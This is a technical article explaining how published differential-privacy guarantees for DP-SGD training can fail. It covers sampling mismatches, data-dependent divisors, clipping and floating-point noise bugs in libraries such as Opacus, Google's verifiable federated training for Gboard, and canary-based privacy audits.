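A complete registry entry can still contain a wrong epsilon. The privacy accountant calculates epsilon from a description of the training run, so the proof and the code can both be correct but concern different algorithms. The mismatches researchers have found look harmless, involving details such as how the program picks its batches or what it divides the noisy sum by.

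### Shuffled batches with a Poisson epsilon

Most training programs shuffle the data, split it into equal batches, go through them in order and then reshuffle, so each example is used exactly once per pass. Poisson subsampling instead makes a new random choice at each step about whether to include each example. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, describe a common practice of training with shuffled batches but reporting the epsilon for Poisson subsampling.

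The reasons are practical. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) points out that engineers who keep shuffling can add clipping and noise to an existing program without rebuilding it. Poisson subsampling can also be slow. But several free accounting tools calculate an almost exact epsilon for Poisson subsampling, and there is no comparable method for shuffling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) still lists this among the main obstacles to precise audits.

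Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and an example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering each batch. Under Poisson subsampling, the example misses every batch about 37% of the time, in which case the model contains nothing about it. Under shuffling, the example always enters exactly one batch, so an attacker can rule out the possibility that it went unused. Shuffled batches also depend on one another. An attacker who can rule out the first 999 knows that the example is in the last one, but the accountant adds up the privacy loss across steps as if each batch were drawn independently.

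Chua, Ghazi and colleagues showed that the gap between the two guarantees can be substantial. Their analysis covered a single pass over the data, and Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) extended it to several passes in *Scalable DP-SGD*. They proved lower bounds on the worst-case leakage of shuffled training, so the true epsilon cannot be smaller. A reported epsilon below such a bound is too low, and showing this doesn't require training a model.

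*Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) gives precise figures for a related scheme, in which the program draws a new batch of fixed size at every step. An example that enters such a batch replaces another. This can change the sum by up to 2C, as under the replace relation, so the program needs twice the noise for the same guarantee. The table compares the two schemes under the add-or-remove relation for 10,000 steps, a 0.1% chance of inclusion and a noise multiplier of 0.8.

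| Delta | Epsilon with fixed-size batches | Epsilon with Poisson subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 10.62 | 0.64 |
| 10^-5 | 12.98 | 0.80 |
| 10^-6 | 15.26 | 0.96 |
| 10^-7 | 17.48 | 1.19 |

A developer who drew fixed-size batches and used the usual accountant would report an epsilon of 0.96 when the correct value is 15.26.

A factor of two in the noise has such a large effect here because random sampling hides an example well only if the steps that use it reveal little. With a noise multiplier of 0.8, one example can shift the sum by 1.25 standard deviations of the noise. If it also replaces an example whose gradient points the opposite way, the shift is 2.5 standard deviations, and an attacker can often pick out the steps that used it. The difference is smaller at high sampling rates, where noise that gives an epsilon of 5 with Poisson subsampling gives about 10 with fixed-size batches.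 VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.61, so the choice of sampling scheme matters a great deal for a run like that.

These worst-case figures assume that every other gradient in the batch points directly away from the target's. Real text would not produce this, so a real attacker would probably learn much less. But this epsilon would still be false, because an epsilon has to hold for all datasets.

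A developer who wants to keep shuffling can publish a valid epsilon by treating the order of the data as fixed in the proof and claiming no privacy benefit from random batches. Google Research included this option in a comparison on advertising data. With the table's settings, each example takes part in ten steps, and the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives an epsilon of about 26 at a delta of 10^-6 (under the zero-out relation). An epsilon that large guarantees almost nothing, but the lower figure of 0.96 doesn't apply to training with shuffled data.

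### Making Poisson batches fit the hardware

The better solution is to train the way the proof assumes. *Scalable DP-SGD* presents a practical method for Poisson subsampling on large datasets by spreading the work over many machines. One difficulty is that Poisson batches vary in size, while the chips that train neural networks run most efficiently on batches of constant size.

Truncated Poisson subsampling deals with this. The developer sets a maximum batch size somewhat above the expected one. The program fills smaller batches with blank entries that contribute nothing and randomly discards surplus examples from larger ones.

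Discarding examples departs from the proof again, but this time the cost is easy to calculate. A truncated run is identical to an ordinary Poisson run unless some batch overflows. If one batch overflows with probability at most p, the chance of any difference over T steps is at most T × p. Applying this to both neighbouring datasets leaves epsilon unchanged and raises delta to

δ′ = δ + (1 + e^ε) × T × p

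An expected batch of 65,536 examples has a standard deviation of about 256. With a maximum of 68,096, about 4% above the expected size, the extra term is below 10^-15 over 100,000 steps at an epsilon of 2. This is far smaller than any delta in use, so the repair has practically no effect on the privacy guarantee.

Readers of a privacy claim should therefore look for a statement of how the training program formed its batches, because a phrase like "We assume Poisson subsampling" describes only the proof.

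### Dividing by a number that depends on the data

Before each update, DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size, which is the number of examples N times the sampling probability. If N is public, this division is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Under the add-or-remove relation, however, N differs between neighbouring datasets, so the program uses a private number without protecting it.

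Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, analysed the consequences of this division, which scales the noise as well as the gradients. The noise in the average is 25% larger with four examples than with five, but less than 0.002% larger with 60,000 than with 60,001. An attacker who knows the noise multiplier can compare the spread of the numbers in an update with the spread that each dataset size would produce. A model with more parameters gives the attacker more numbers to compare, so the guarantee weakens as the model grows. The usual accountants do not include the number of parameters in their calculations.

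Wang and colleagues prove that the claimed limit can fail when every example is in every batch. For lower sampling probabilities, they show only that the guarantee they can derive is weaker than the claimed one in some settings, so a violation is possible but not certain.

Wang and colleagues also audited single training steps of four published methods, DPSUR, DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage, on standard collections of small images. Each test compared a dataset of four images with one of five, over 10,000 trials. All four leaked more than the claimed limit allows. The excess was large for the three that divide by the expected batch size and smaller for DPSUR, which divides by the actual one. For those three, they used an older version of Opacus that matches the published descriptions, because the methods' own code relied on versions that divide differently. DP-FETA also leaked more than the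 limit allows in a separate test with its original version of Opacus, which compared datasets of three and four images.

Opacus has changed its default divisor over the years. According to the paper's table of versions, releases 0.12 and 0.13 divide by the actual batch size, 0.14 and 0.15 by the expected batch size, and 1.0 to 1.5.4 by the expected batch size rounded down to a whole number. The paper's introduction dates the last change to 1.5, which doesn't match the table. In 1.5.4, users can instead have Opacus sum the gradients without dividing, which matches the standard proof.

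With a sampling probability of 0.5%, adding one example changes the rounded divisor at only one dataset size in 200. At the other 199, the divisor stays the same and the usual guarantee holds. But when the divisor does change, it changes by much more than it would without rounding. For example, going from 140,199 to 140,200 examples moves it from 700 to 701. For this pair, Wang and colleagues calculate that the guarantee for 200 steps can be significantly weaker than the one Opacus reports.

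Cebere and colleagues' audit of privacy libraries also flagged Opacus for using the private dataset size. They describe this as a violation for small datasets and note that the privacy loss shrinks as the dataset grows. In an example from an earlier bug report, Opacus's accountant computed an epsilon of about 1.2, while an audit measured about 2.5. In February 2026, Cebere and colleagues wrote that a similar report was more than two years old and that Opacus's maintainers had still not fixed the problem.

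For a large language model, this flaw is probably minor. The audits cover tiny datasets and one step at a time, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an unsound limit for one step does not by itself prove a violation over a whole run. The divisor also mainly reveals how many examples there are, which tells an attacker whether a certain patient's letter is in the data only if the attacker already knows exactly how many other letters there are. The definition of differential privacy allows for such an attacker, so the proof has a gap, but few real attackers know that much.

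Some researchers do not accept that the standard proof is about the wrong algorithm. *How Private are DP-SGD implementations?* treats the division as part of the learning rate and analyses only the noisy sum. This is sound if the developer chose a constant divisor without consulting the data. Lebeda and colleagues likewise treat the expected batch size as public.

The two positions are compatible. Cebere and colleagues recommend that libraries ask the user for the dataset size or, if it is not public, that they release a noisy version of it and count that release against the privacy budget. Stating the guarantee under the zero-out relation also solves the problem for division by the expected batch size, because a blank entry leaves N unchanged. Epsilon stays the same under this relation. The replace relation also keeps N constant, but the developer would have to recalculate epsilon, which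 would usually be higher.

### Wrong formulas and missing entries

Sometimes the developer describes the algorithm correctly but makes a mistake in the calculation. Ted found such a mistake in a data release by OhmConnect, a company that used differential privacy to share smart meter data from its virtual power plant. The release didn't involve language models, but the mistake concerns amplification by sampling, which DP-SGD also relies on.

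OhmConnect's release had an epsilon of 6.8 before taking into account that it used only a sample of the data, with a sampling factor of 0.124. The technical paper multiplied the two numbers and reported an epsilon of 0.843. The correct formula is

ε = ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)) = 4.72

A single person's record is in the sample with probability 0.124, and its presence can then multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^6.8, or about 898. Otherwise the factor is 1. The weighted average of the two factors is about 112, which has a natural logarithm of 4.72. The technical paper in effect averaged the exponents instead of the factors. This makes little difference for small epsilons, as an original epsilon of 0.1 would become 0.0130 by the correct formula and 0.0124 by multiplication. But at an epsilon of 6.8, the published figure implies that the data can multiply an attacker's odds by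 at most 2.3, while the correct limit is 112.

Even an epsilon of 4.72 may be too low. The formula assumes uniform random sampling, but the technical paper also mentions stratified sampling, which draws from separate groups. Ted could not tell whether amplification still applies. If it doesn't, epsilon remains 6.8.

Lebeda and colleagues point out that some popular accounting software also relies on a false assumption. It finds the worst pair of neighbouring datasets for one step and assumes that this pair stays the worst over many steps. In their small counterexample, a program reports one private bit correctly with probability 3/4, and includes the decisive record with probability 1/2. For one step, the worst case is always the comparison of the dataset that has the record with the one that lacks it. For two steps, at an epsilon of about 0.29, this comparison gives a delta of 0.17, but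 the reverse comparison gives 0.23. Software that checked only the first comparison would report too low a delta.

Calculating both directions and taking the larger result avoids this error, as Google's library already does. For the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD, Lebeda and colleagues searched a wide range of settings and found no case where the shortcut fails. They conjecture that none exists but have not proved it.

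A correct calculation can also leave out part of the process. Google's statistics on vaccination searches have a published epsilon of 2.19 per user per day, but according to Ted this doesn't include the budget for a private step that classifies the searches. One of LinkedIn's labour market reports includes a preparatory step with no privacy protection, which Ted says makes an exact guarantee technically impossible. For a language model, the corresponding omission is the trial runs developers use to choose training settings, such as VaultGemma's learning rates.

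### When the attacker sees only the final model

All these errors make a model look more private than its proof can support, but one standard assumption has the opposite effect. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes the attacker can see the model after every training step, although most developers release only the last version. Annamalai and colleagues say this assumption is not entirely realistic and that researchers make it because they have few ways to prove guarantees without it.

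The difference can be large. With the settings in the table, an example takes part in about ten of 10,000 steps. An attacker who sees every step can examine each of those ten separately, where the example contributes up to C against noise of 0.8C. An attacker who sees only the final model has only the total. If the steps added up, the ten contributions would come to at most 10C, against combined noise of 80C.

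In a neural network the steps don't simply add up, because each update changes the gradients that follow. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating the leakage as if they did. This estimate predicted audit results for various training procedures, and a developer can calculate it before training starts, so it is useful for planning a run. However, the paper also constructs artificial examples in which the estimate is lower than the true leakage, so nobody can publish it as a guarantee.

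For some systems the pessimistic assumption is close to the truth. Gboard's training sends the current model to thousands of phones in every round, and some developers of open models publish intermediate versions. For a model released only once, the assumption leaves a margin of safety, which may be large enough to offset a mistake such as reporting an epsilon calculated for Poisson sampling when the training data was shuffled. But no one has proved how large the margin is for a neural network, so a developer can't use it to correct for the mistake and still claim a proven epsilon.

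## Whether the code and the machine do what the proof assumes

A program can implement an algorithm incorrectly even when the algorithm's privacy proof is correct. Such mistakes are easy to miss in private training because adding too little noise does not crash the program and makes the model more accurate, which looks like progress.

Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD that Stevens and colleagues published in 2022, is the best-documented case. Their code trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy, at a claimed epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of one in 100,000. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the method in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), partly because it outperformed the best earlier methods by a factor of 30.

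Researchers trained 100,000 models on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, and another 100,000 on the same collection plus one extra image, mislabelled and marked with a checkerboard pattern. They guessed that a model had seen the extra image if its prediction error on that image was below a threshold. They guessed this for 4,922 of the models that had seen the image and 174 of those that had not. The claimed epsilon of 0.21 allows a ratio of about 1.23 between these rates, but the measured ratio was 28. After allowing for chance, they were nearly certain that the true epsilon was above 2.79. Training about 1,000 models, which takes eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claimed value with 99% confidence.

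### Averaging before clipping

The program averaged and clipped in the wrong order. DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient before it averages over the batch. But deep learning software usually averages the prediction errors first, so every gradient that reaches the clipping step is already divided by the batch size. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) sets the two versions side by side. With B for the batch size, they are

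correct: (1/B) × sum of clip(gradient) + noise

faulty: sum of clip(gradient / B) + noise

The correct and faulty versions add the same noise. Suppose the batch has four examples, and the clipping limit and noise multiplier are both 1. In the correct version, one example can move the average by at most 1/4, so the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 1/4. In the faulty version, averaging first shrinks a gradient of length 8 to 2, and clipping then cuts it to 1. This example moves the result by 1, which is four standard deviations of the noise instead of one. Stevens and colleagues used batches of 4,096, so their noise was too small by a factor of 4,096.

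Many examples would behave just as intended. A gradient of length 1 shrinks to 1/4 and moves the result by 1/4 in either version. Only examples with unusually long gradients gain extra influence, and those are the ones that clipping is there to restrain. (Backpropagation Clipping limits the signals in each layer instead of whole gradients, but the mistake has the same form.)

Tramèr and colleagues suggest a simple check on the length of the batch gradient. If one example can contribute at most s, a batch of B examples can't produce a gradient longer than B × s. In the small example, s is supposed to be 1/4, so the batch gradient should never be longer than 1, but the faulty code can produce one of length 4. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise to match the theory, which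 makes the model much less accurate.

Other implementation errors have effects of a similar size. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) planted three errors in DP-SGD, all modelled on documented failures: a clipping limit that didn't match the declared sensitivity, noise on the wrong scale, and a sampling rate different from the accountant's. The claimed epsilon was 8, but the true values ranged from 12.12 to 21.98. One established auditing method detected none of the errors, and another detected two.

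### Replaying a program with its noise frozen

Training thousands of copies of a large language model to look for a bug is impractical, and even a successful audit of this kind shows only that something is wrong, not which line to fix. Cebere and colleagues reviewed 12 privacy libraries using a test that needs less computation but requires the source code. It relies on the fact that, in a correct program, private data can affect later steps only through the functions that add noise.

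1. The developer marks those functions, along with any values that should not depend on the data, such as the number of steps.
2. The tool runs the program on a small dataset. For every call to a marked function, it records the input, the settings, the output and the state of the random number generator.
3. It runs the program again on a neighbouring dataset, but now each noise function returns its recorded output instead of computing a new one.
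4. It compares the two runs. All the noisy values are identical, so the rest of the program should behave identically too. If the second run takes a different branch, or a marked value changes, private data has bypassed the noise.
5. It compares the inputs to each noise function. If they differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the noise is too weak.

In one demonstration, a program counts records, doubles the count and adds noise suited to a sensitivity of 1. The noise function receives 6 for three records and 8 for four. These inputs differ by more than 1, so the program fails the test, which identifies the faulty call. To check the noise function itself, an extended version of the test runs it many times on both recorded inputs and estimates the privacy loss from the results.

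A program can pass this test and still have bugs, because the test covers only the datasets and branches that someone tried. Cebere and colleagues also stopped examining each implementation once they found a bug in it. Their total of 13 is therefore a minimum.

### Training code and tabular tools

The bugs were in eight of the 12 libraries, and nearly all were in tools for tabular data. The table gives examples.

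| Type of error | Where | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity too low | SmartNoise SDK, covariance | The code clips the data, then calculates from the unclipped original, so one outlier can have unlimited influence |
| Sensitivity too low | Diffprivlib, linear regression | The code uses only the lower bound of each variable, which may be zero |
| Too little noise | Synthcity, PrivBayes | One choice of settings turns the noise off |
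| Privacy loss not counted | MOSTLY AI | Two noisy procedures run on one column, but the accounting includes only one, so the true epsilon can be double |
| Private data used without noise | Diffprivlib, logistic regression | The list of possible labels comes from the data, so a rare label reveals that someone has it |
| Private data used without noise | Opacus, DP-SGD | The update depends on the exact number of examples |

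One of the bugs, a wrong formula in SmartNoise SQL, makes the library's privacy accountant fall back on a more cautious rule and report more privacy loss than necessary.

The Opacus bug from the previous section is the only one of these bugs that affects DP-SGD. Cebere and colleagues detected no violations in JAX-Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy, two other libraries for private training. This is mildly reassuring for language models, but they tested only programs that run on one machine. Large models are trained on many machines, which leaves more room for mistakes in dividing the noise among them.

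They found another weakness in Opacus when they fed the libraries infinite values and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). A check for values above the limit lets NaN through, because the comparison returns false. A sum that includes NaN is also NaN, however much noise the program adds, so the output reveals that the record containing it was there. Of the libraries in this test, only Google's consistently filtered out such values or stopped with an error before using any privacy budget.

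Few of the fixes are documented. Cebere and colleagues gave the maintainers 60 days before publishing details, and promised to add later how each bug was dealt with. The original research code for JAM, a method for generating synthetic tables, had the correct sensitivity of 4, and the error seems to have been introduced when the code moved to a new package. Cebere and colleagues advise developers to use libraries such as OpenDP, which build programs from approved parts and calculate the sensitivity automatically, but existing software often needs a substantial rewrite to use them.

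### Noise with gaps in it

Even if the code is correct, the machine cannot generate exactly the noise that the proof assumes. That noise comes from a continuous distribution, in which every value is possible. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so some values never occur.

Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, illustrates how noise can fail to hide a count with a program that adds a random even number to it. However large the noise is, the result is odd exactly when the true count is odd, so an attacker who has to choose between 6 and 7 will always be right.

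Ordinary noise can have the same flaw in its last digits. Noise for simple statistics commonly comes from the Laplace distribution. To draw it, a program usually takes a random number between 0 and 1, computes its logarithm and scales the result. The random numbers come from an evenly spaced set, and rounding after the logarithm makes some results too frequent and others impossible. The set of possible outputs therefore differs slightly depending on whether the true answer is 0 or 1. In Mironov's example, with an epsilon of 1/3, the output 1.5 + 2 × 2^-52 can come only from a true answer of 1, and 1.5 + 3 × 2^-52 only from a true answer of 0. The two outputs differ by about 2 × 10^-16. Either output breaks the guarantee for every epsilon, because one of the two probabilities that the definition compares is zero.

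All four general-purpose privacy systems that Mironov examined had this flaw. Mironov proposed a repair, the snapping mechanism, which rounds the noisy result to a coarser grid, and proved on paper that it works. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (Susag and Hsu, 2026) gave the first automated proof for an actual implementation 14 years later. Susag and Hsu's tool calculates the exact probability of every output. They used it on 16-bit numbers, of which there are only 65,536, whereas ordinary software uses 32 or 64 bits.

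DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, which programs generate by a different method. In *Are We There Yet?* (2021), Jin, McMurtry and colleagues showed that common Gaussian generators, including PyTorch's, also leave gaps in the values they can output. They then attacked a digit classifier being trained with Opacus. The attacker saw the 26,010 numbers in one batch's noisy gradient and knew the two batches it could have come from. For each number, the attacker checked which batch could have produced its exact digits. When the batches differed in an image whose label no other image shared, the attacker identified the right batch up to 92.56% of the time. When that image resembled the rest of the batch, the attack did no better than guessing.

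More noise made the attack more successful because large floating-point numbers are spaced further apart, which leaves fewer possible values. A smaller stated epsilon can therefore mean less protection against this kind of leak.

Whole-number noise avoids the gaps, but Jin and colleagues found that the usual programs for generating it take longer to draw a large value than a small one. Someone who can time the program can estimate the noise and subtract it. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) describes another leak, in which the number of digits in the output depends on the true answer, and gives a provable repair. The repaired program tracks an upper and a lower bound on the exact noisy result and keeps adding random digits until both bounds round to the same number. The output is then the same as if the program had drawn perfect noise and rounded afterwards, and rounding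 a private output keeps it private. Slides by Desfontaines (2023) list OpenDP as repaired and Diffprivlib as still vulnerable for every distribution except Laplace. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) mentions an audit by Chourasia and colleagues that found several vulnerabilities of this type in Apple's system.

### How much the gaps matter for a large model

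None of these attacks targeted a large language model, and the attack on DP-SGD would be hard to use against one. It needs the noisy gradient of a single batch, which someone who downloads a finished model never sees. The risk is greater when training is spread over many phones and outsiders can see individual updates. Lower precision may also increase the risk, according to *Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2024), and developers like low precision because it is fast.

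The usual privacy proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees every update, and it assumes perfect noise. Strictly speaking, an epsilon for ordinary floating-point DP-SGD therefore applies to an idealised version of the training run. The guarantee for the actual run may be almost identical, but someone would have to prove that.

A strict repair takes a lot of computation at this scale. VaultGemma's training run would have needed about 100 trillion random numbers at one per parameter per step. Kalinin and Pagh (2026), in *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy*, refer to quadrillions of random numbers. Opacus has a "secure mode" against floating-point attacks, but Kalinin and Pagh regard it as a heuristic without a formal guarantee.

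Kalinin and Pagh's own method gives the same result as adding Gaussian noise and rounding to a randomly shifted grid, but it draws the rounded value directly. The rounding counts as post-processing, so the developer can keep the epsilon from the usual accountant. In tests on an image classifier and on BERT-Base, a small language model, the method made training 3% to 7% longer. Whole-number Gaussian noise made it about 45% longer for the classifier and 320% longer for BERT-Base. The method doesn't protect against timing attacks. Developers of larger models may be able to use it to close the floating-point gap with a modest increase in training time, but Kalinin and Pagh haven't tested it at that size.

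### Google's verifiable training for Gboard

All these checks require access to the code, and an outsider also needs some assurance that the company ran that code. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) listed verifying privacy guarantees on the server among the main unsolved problems for systems like Gboard's. Phone owners could, with a lot of effort, inspect the software on their own devices, but they could not check what Google's servers did.

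Google has since built a system that addresses this, following a design from *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024). *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google now uses it to train models for Gboard. The system relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide data from the machine's operator and let outsiders verify which program is running.

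1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy contains the complete training program, written in Python, and digital fingerprints of the software that may run it.
2. A phone checks that the log includes this policy and the software of the key service, which itself runs in trusted execution environments and holds the decryption keys.
3. The phone encrypts its training data and uploads it, tied to that policy.
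4. A server asks for the keys. The key service releases them only if the server proves that it is a trusted execution environment running the permitted software.
5. The program trains the model and releases only the results that its code allows, such as model versions with noise added.

The system also guards against a leak after a crash. If a server could repeat a training round with fresh noise, the operator would get two noisy versions of the same result and could average out some of the noise. The key service therefore tracks what the program has released, and the program can resume only from that point or later.

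Collecting the uploads first also made training more efficient. In the old system, a phone had to be available at the right moment and finish its share of the computation. A Japanese model trained that way used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, out of 35.5 million that were available at some point. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. It can also spread each phone's contributions evenly. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, this reduced the most times any phone took part from eight to three.

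Daly and colleagues compared another English model with the one already in use, on 3.5 million phones each. Typing speed and the share of words users corrected stayed about the same, while rho, the privacy parameter Google publishes for Gboard, fell from 0.641 to 0.215. This lowers epsilon from about 8.3 to 4.7 at a delta of 10^-10, by the conversion used earlier for Gboard's Spanish model. An attacker with a 1% false positive rate could identify at most about 5% of the people in the data, down from 12%.

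The largest model that Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need protected graphics processors and faster links between machines, so the system is still far from training a chatbot.

### What an outsider can check, and what remains a matter of trust

Anyone can now read the log and see every program that may process the uploads, even without owning a participating phone. The software is open source, and outsiders can rebuild it, compare the fingerprints, and read how the program clips, adds noise and calculates the privacy loss. The paper's sample policy sets an upper limit on rho, and the program stops if the calculated value exceeds it. Some material can stay secret, such as settings that Google supplies while the program runs, but auditors can see how the program uses it.

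Much of the remaining trust is in the hardware. Outsiders have to believe that the protected areas of the system's AMD and Intel processors are as isolated as the manufacturers intend. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current protected areas have known security weaknesses. Phones used to upload only model updates but now upload the training data itself, so someone who broke the hardware protection while the keys were still valid could read what people had typed. The keys expire after a set time, such as 30 days, but the key service enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

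Side channels, such as the time a computation takes, are another risk. In one known side channel, the operator can see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round. The privacy calculation therefore leaves out any benefit from random batches, which makes the published guarantee weaker but keeps it valid despite this leak. Google may hide this information in future and claim a smaller rho.

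The log proves which code had access to the data, and the hardware can prove that this code ran, but neither shows that the code is private. For example, a program that averaged gradients before clipping them would pass all of these checks. Cebere and colleagues raise the same objection to cryptographic proofs of training, which confirm that a program followed its description even if the description is wrong.

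To show programmers how to use the system, the paper by Daly and colleagues includes a short program that adds up values from phones and releases the total plus a random whole number from −10 to 10. If one person's data raises the total from 100 to 101, the program has a 1 in 21 chance of outputting 111, which it could never do without that person's data. Delta would therefore have to be almost 5% for a single release. This is only a teaching example, and nobody claims that it is differentially private. But the system would log, verify and run it just as it would a correct program, so the guarantee still depends on someone competent reading the code.

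## How an audit measures leakage, and what it can show

People who cannot judge the training code can still test the models it produces. In a privacy audit, the auditor plants a canary (an artificial example) in some training runs and leaves it out of others. The auditor then uses an attack to guess whether each finished model was trained on the canary. The privacy proof gives an upper limit on epsilon, and a successful attack gives a lower limit, called the empirical epsilon. If the lower limit is above the stated epsilon, the privacy claim is false. In 2022, such an audit exposed the faulty clipping code.

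### From counts to an epsilon

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it. The attack detects the canary in 300 of the first group and wrongly reports it in 10 of the second. The true positive rate is 30% and the false positive rate is 1%. Their ratio is 30, and the natural logarithm of 30 is about 3.4.

Chance affects both counts, so the auditor calculates a 95% confidence interval for each rate and uses the ends that are least favourable to the attack. The usual method, Clopper-Pearson, gives a true positive rate of at least 27.2% and a false positive rate of at most 1.83%. The lower limit is then

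ε ≥ ln((0.272 − δ) / 0.0183) ≈ 2.7

when delta is negligible. Each of the two ends is wrong with a probability of at most 2.5%, so the auditor can be at least 95% confident in the result. It refutes a claimed epsilon of 2 but not a claimed epsilon of 3.

The number of runs limits how large an empirical epsilon this method can report. Suppose the attack detects the canary in all 1,000 models trained with it and raises no false alarms in 1,000 models trained without it. The false positive rate could still be as high as 0.37%, and the true positive rate could be as low as 99.63%. The empirical epsilon is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, so even a program that printed its training data in full would get only about 5.6. To refute a stated epsilon of 8, the auditor would need about 11,000 models of each kind.

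Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, get around this by using what they know about DP-SGD. Because its noise is Gaussian, the attacker's task resembles telling apart two bell curves, as with Gboard's Spanish model. The two error rates show how far apart the centres of the curves are. This distance, called mu (μ), is at least

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(rate of missed canaries)

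where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, and both rates are the upper ends of their intervals. In the example, μ is at least 2.09 − 0.61 = 1.48, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 7.0 at a delta of one in 100,000.

The same 300 detections and 10 false alarms therefore give an epsilon of 2.7 or 7.0, depending on the calculation. The calculation that gives 7.0 infers the probability of very rare outcomes from common ones, so it is reliable only if the leakage has the Gaussian form. If it does, this method needs far fewer observations. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, 1,000 were enough for an accurate estimate, while the direct ratio needed 100 million.

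### Many runs, two runs or one

Training a large language model thousands of times is too expensive. Nasr and colleagues need only two training runs, because they treat every step as a separate experiment. Their canary is a gradient rather than a piece of text, and it is zero except in one entry, which has the largest magnitude that clipping allows. At each step, the auditor compares a noisy gradient that includes the canary with one that does not. The auditor then combines the results from all the steps into an epsilon for the whole run. They measured an epsilon of 7.09 for an image classifier with a stated epsilon of 8, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos.

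This kind of audit requires the auditor to see and alter every training step. Most of these audits also put the canary into every batch, so they can detect when training adds too little noise but would probably miss a sampling error, such as calculating epsilon for Poisson subsampling when the batches were shuffled.

An outsider usually sees only the finished model, and audits with that access measure much less leakage. Nasr and colleagues compared 1,000 CIFAR-10 models trained with a canary image to 1,000 trained without it, and measured an empirical epsilon of about 1.6 where the stated epsilon was 8. On a collection of random images, they measured no leakage.

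Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, raised such figures by changing the model's initial parameters. The proof for DP-SGD holds for any initial parameters, so an auditor may choose the worst ones for privacy. They first trained each model without privacy on similar images. Ordinary images then produced small gradients during private training, which made the canary easier to detect. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

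| Stated epsilon | MNIST, random start | MNIST, worst-case start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, worst-case start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

These models trained on 30,000 digits or 25,000 photos. With 1,000 images, the empirical epsilon at a stated epsilon of 10 rose to 7.21 for MNIST and 6.95 for CIFAR-10. Each figure is the average of five audits with 200 models each. With so few models, the direct ratio could not exceed about 3.3, so the results depend on the Gaussian calculation. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also used the whole dataset at every training step, which makes auditing easier, but developers don't train language models that way.

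An empirical epsilon slightly above the stated one does not prove a violation, though one far above it is much stronger evidence. When Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained only the last layer of a larger classifier, the highest of their five estimates was 1.37 for a stated epsilon of 1 and 4.28 for a stated epsilon of 4. They attribute the excess to random variation. Auditors also tend to choose the attack's detection threshold using the same results they then report, which makes the stated confidence too high. Annamalai and colleagues criticise several well-known audits, including Annamalai's own, for reporting invalid confidence intervals.

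In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proposed an audit that requires only one training run. As *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* describes it, the auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, an attacker guesses the result of every coin flip. If epsilon is 1 and delta is zero, the attacker can expect to get at most 73% of the guesses right, so 900 correct guesses out of 1,000 would refute a claim that the training meets this guarantee.

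The method takes little compute but is imprecise. It underestimates the leakage even when the algorithm only adds Gaussian noise to a simple statistic, however carefully the auditor chooses the settings. For DP-SGD, the best one-run result in a survey by Annamalai and colleagues was an estimated epsilon of about 4.5 when the stated value was 8, and that auditor could see every step and insert gradients. One newer method gives accurate results for simple algorithms, but it may need millions of extra records, which could make the model less useful. The developer also has to cooperate, because someone must flip the coins before training starts.

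### Auditing a model that already exists

Auditors who receive a finished model can't add test passages to its training data, so they have to use membership inference on ordinary text, comparing passages the model was trained on with passages it was not. This gives a weak signal, because a typical web page is used in very few training steps and resembles thousands of others, so the model may predict it well even without having trained on it. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* applied one of the strongest known attacks, which requires training many comparison models, to language models with up to a billion parameters. The attack did better than guessing but was far from reliable.

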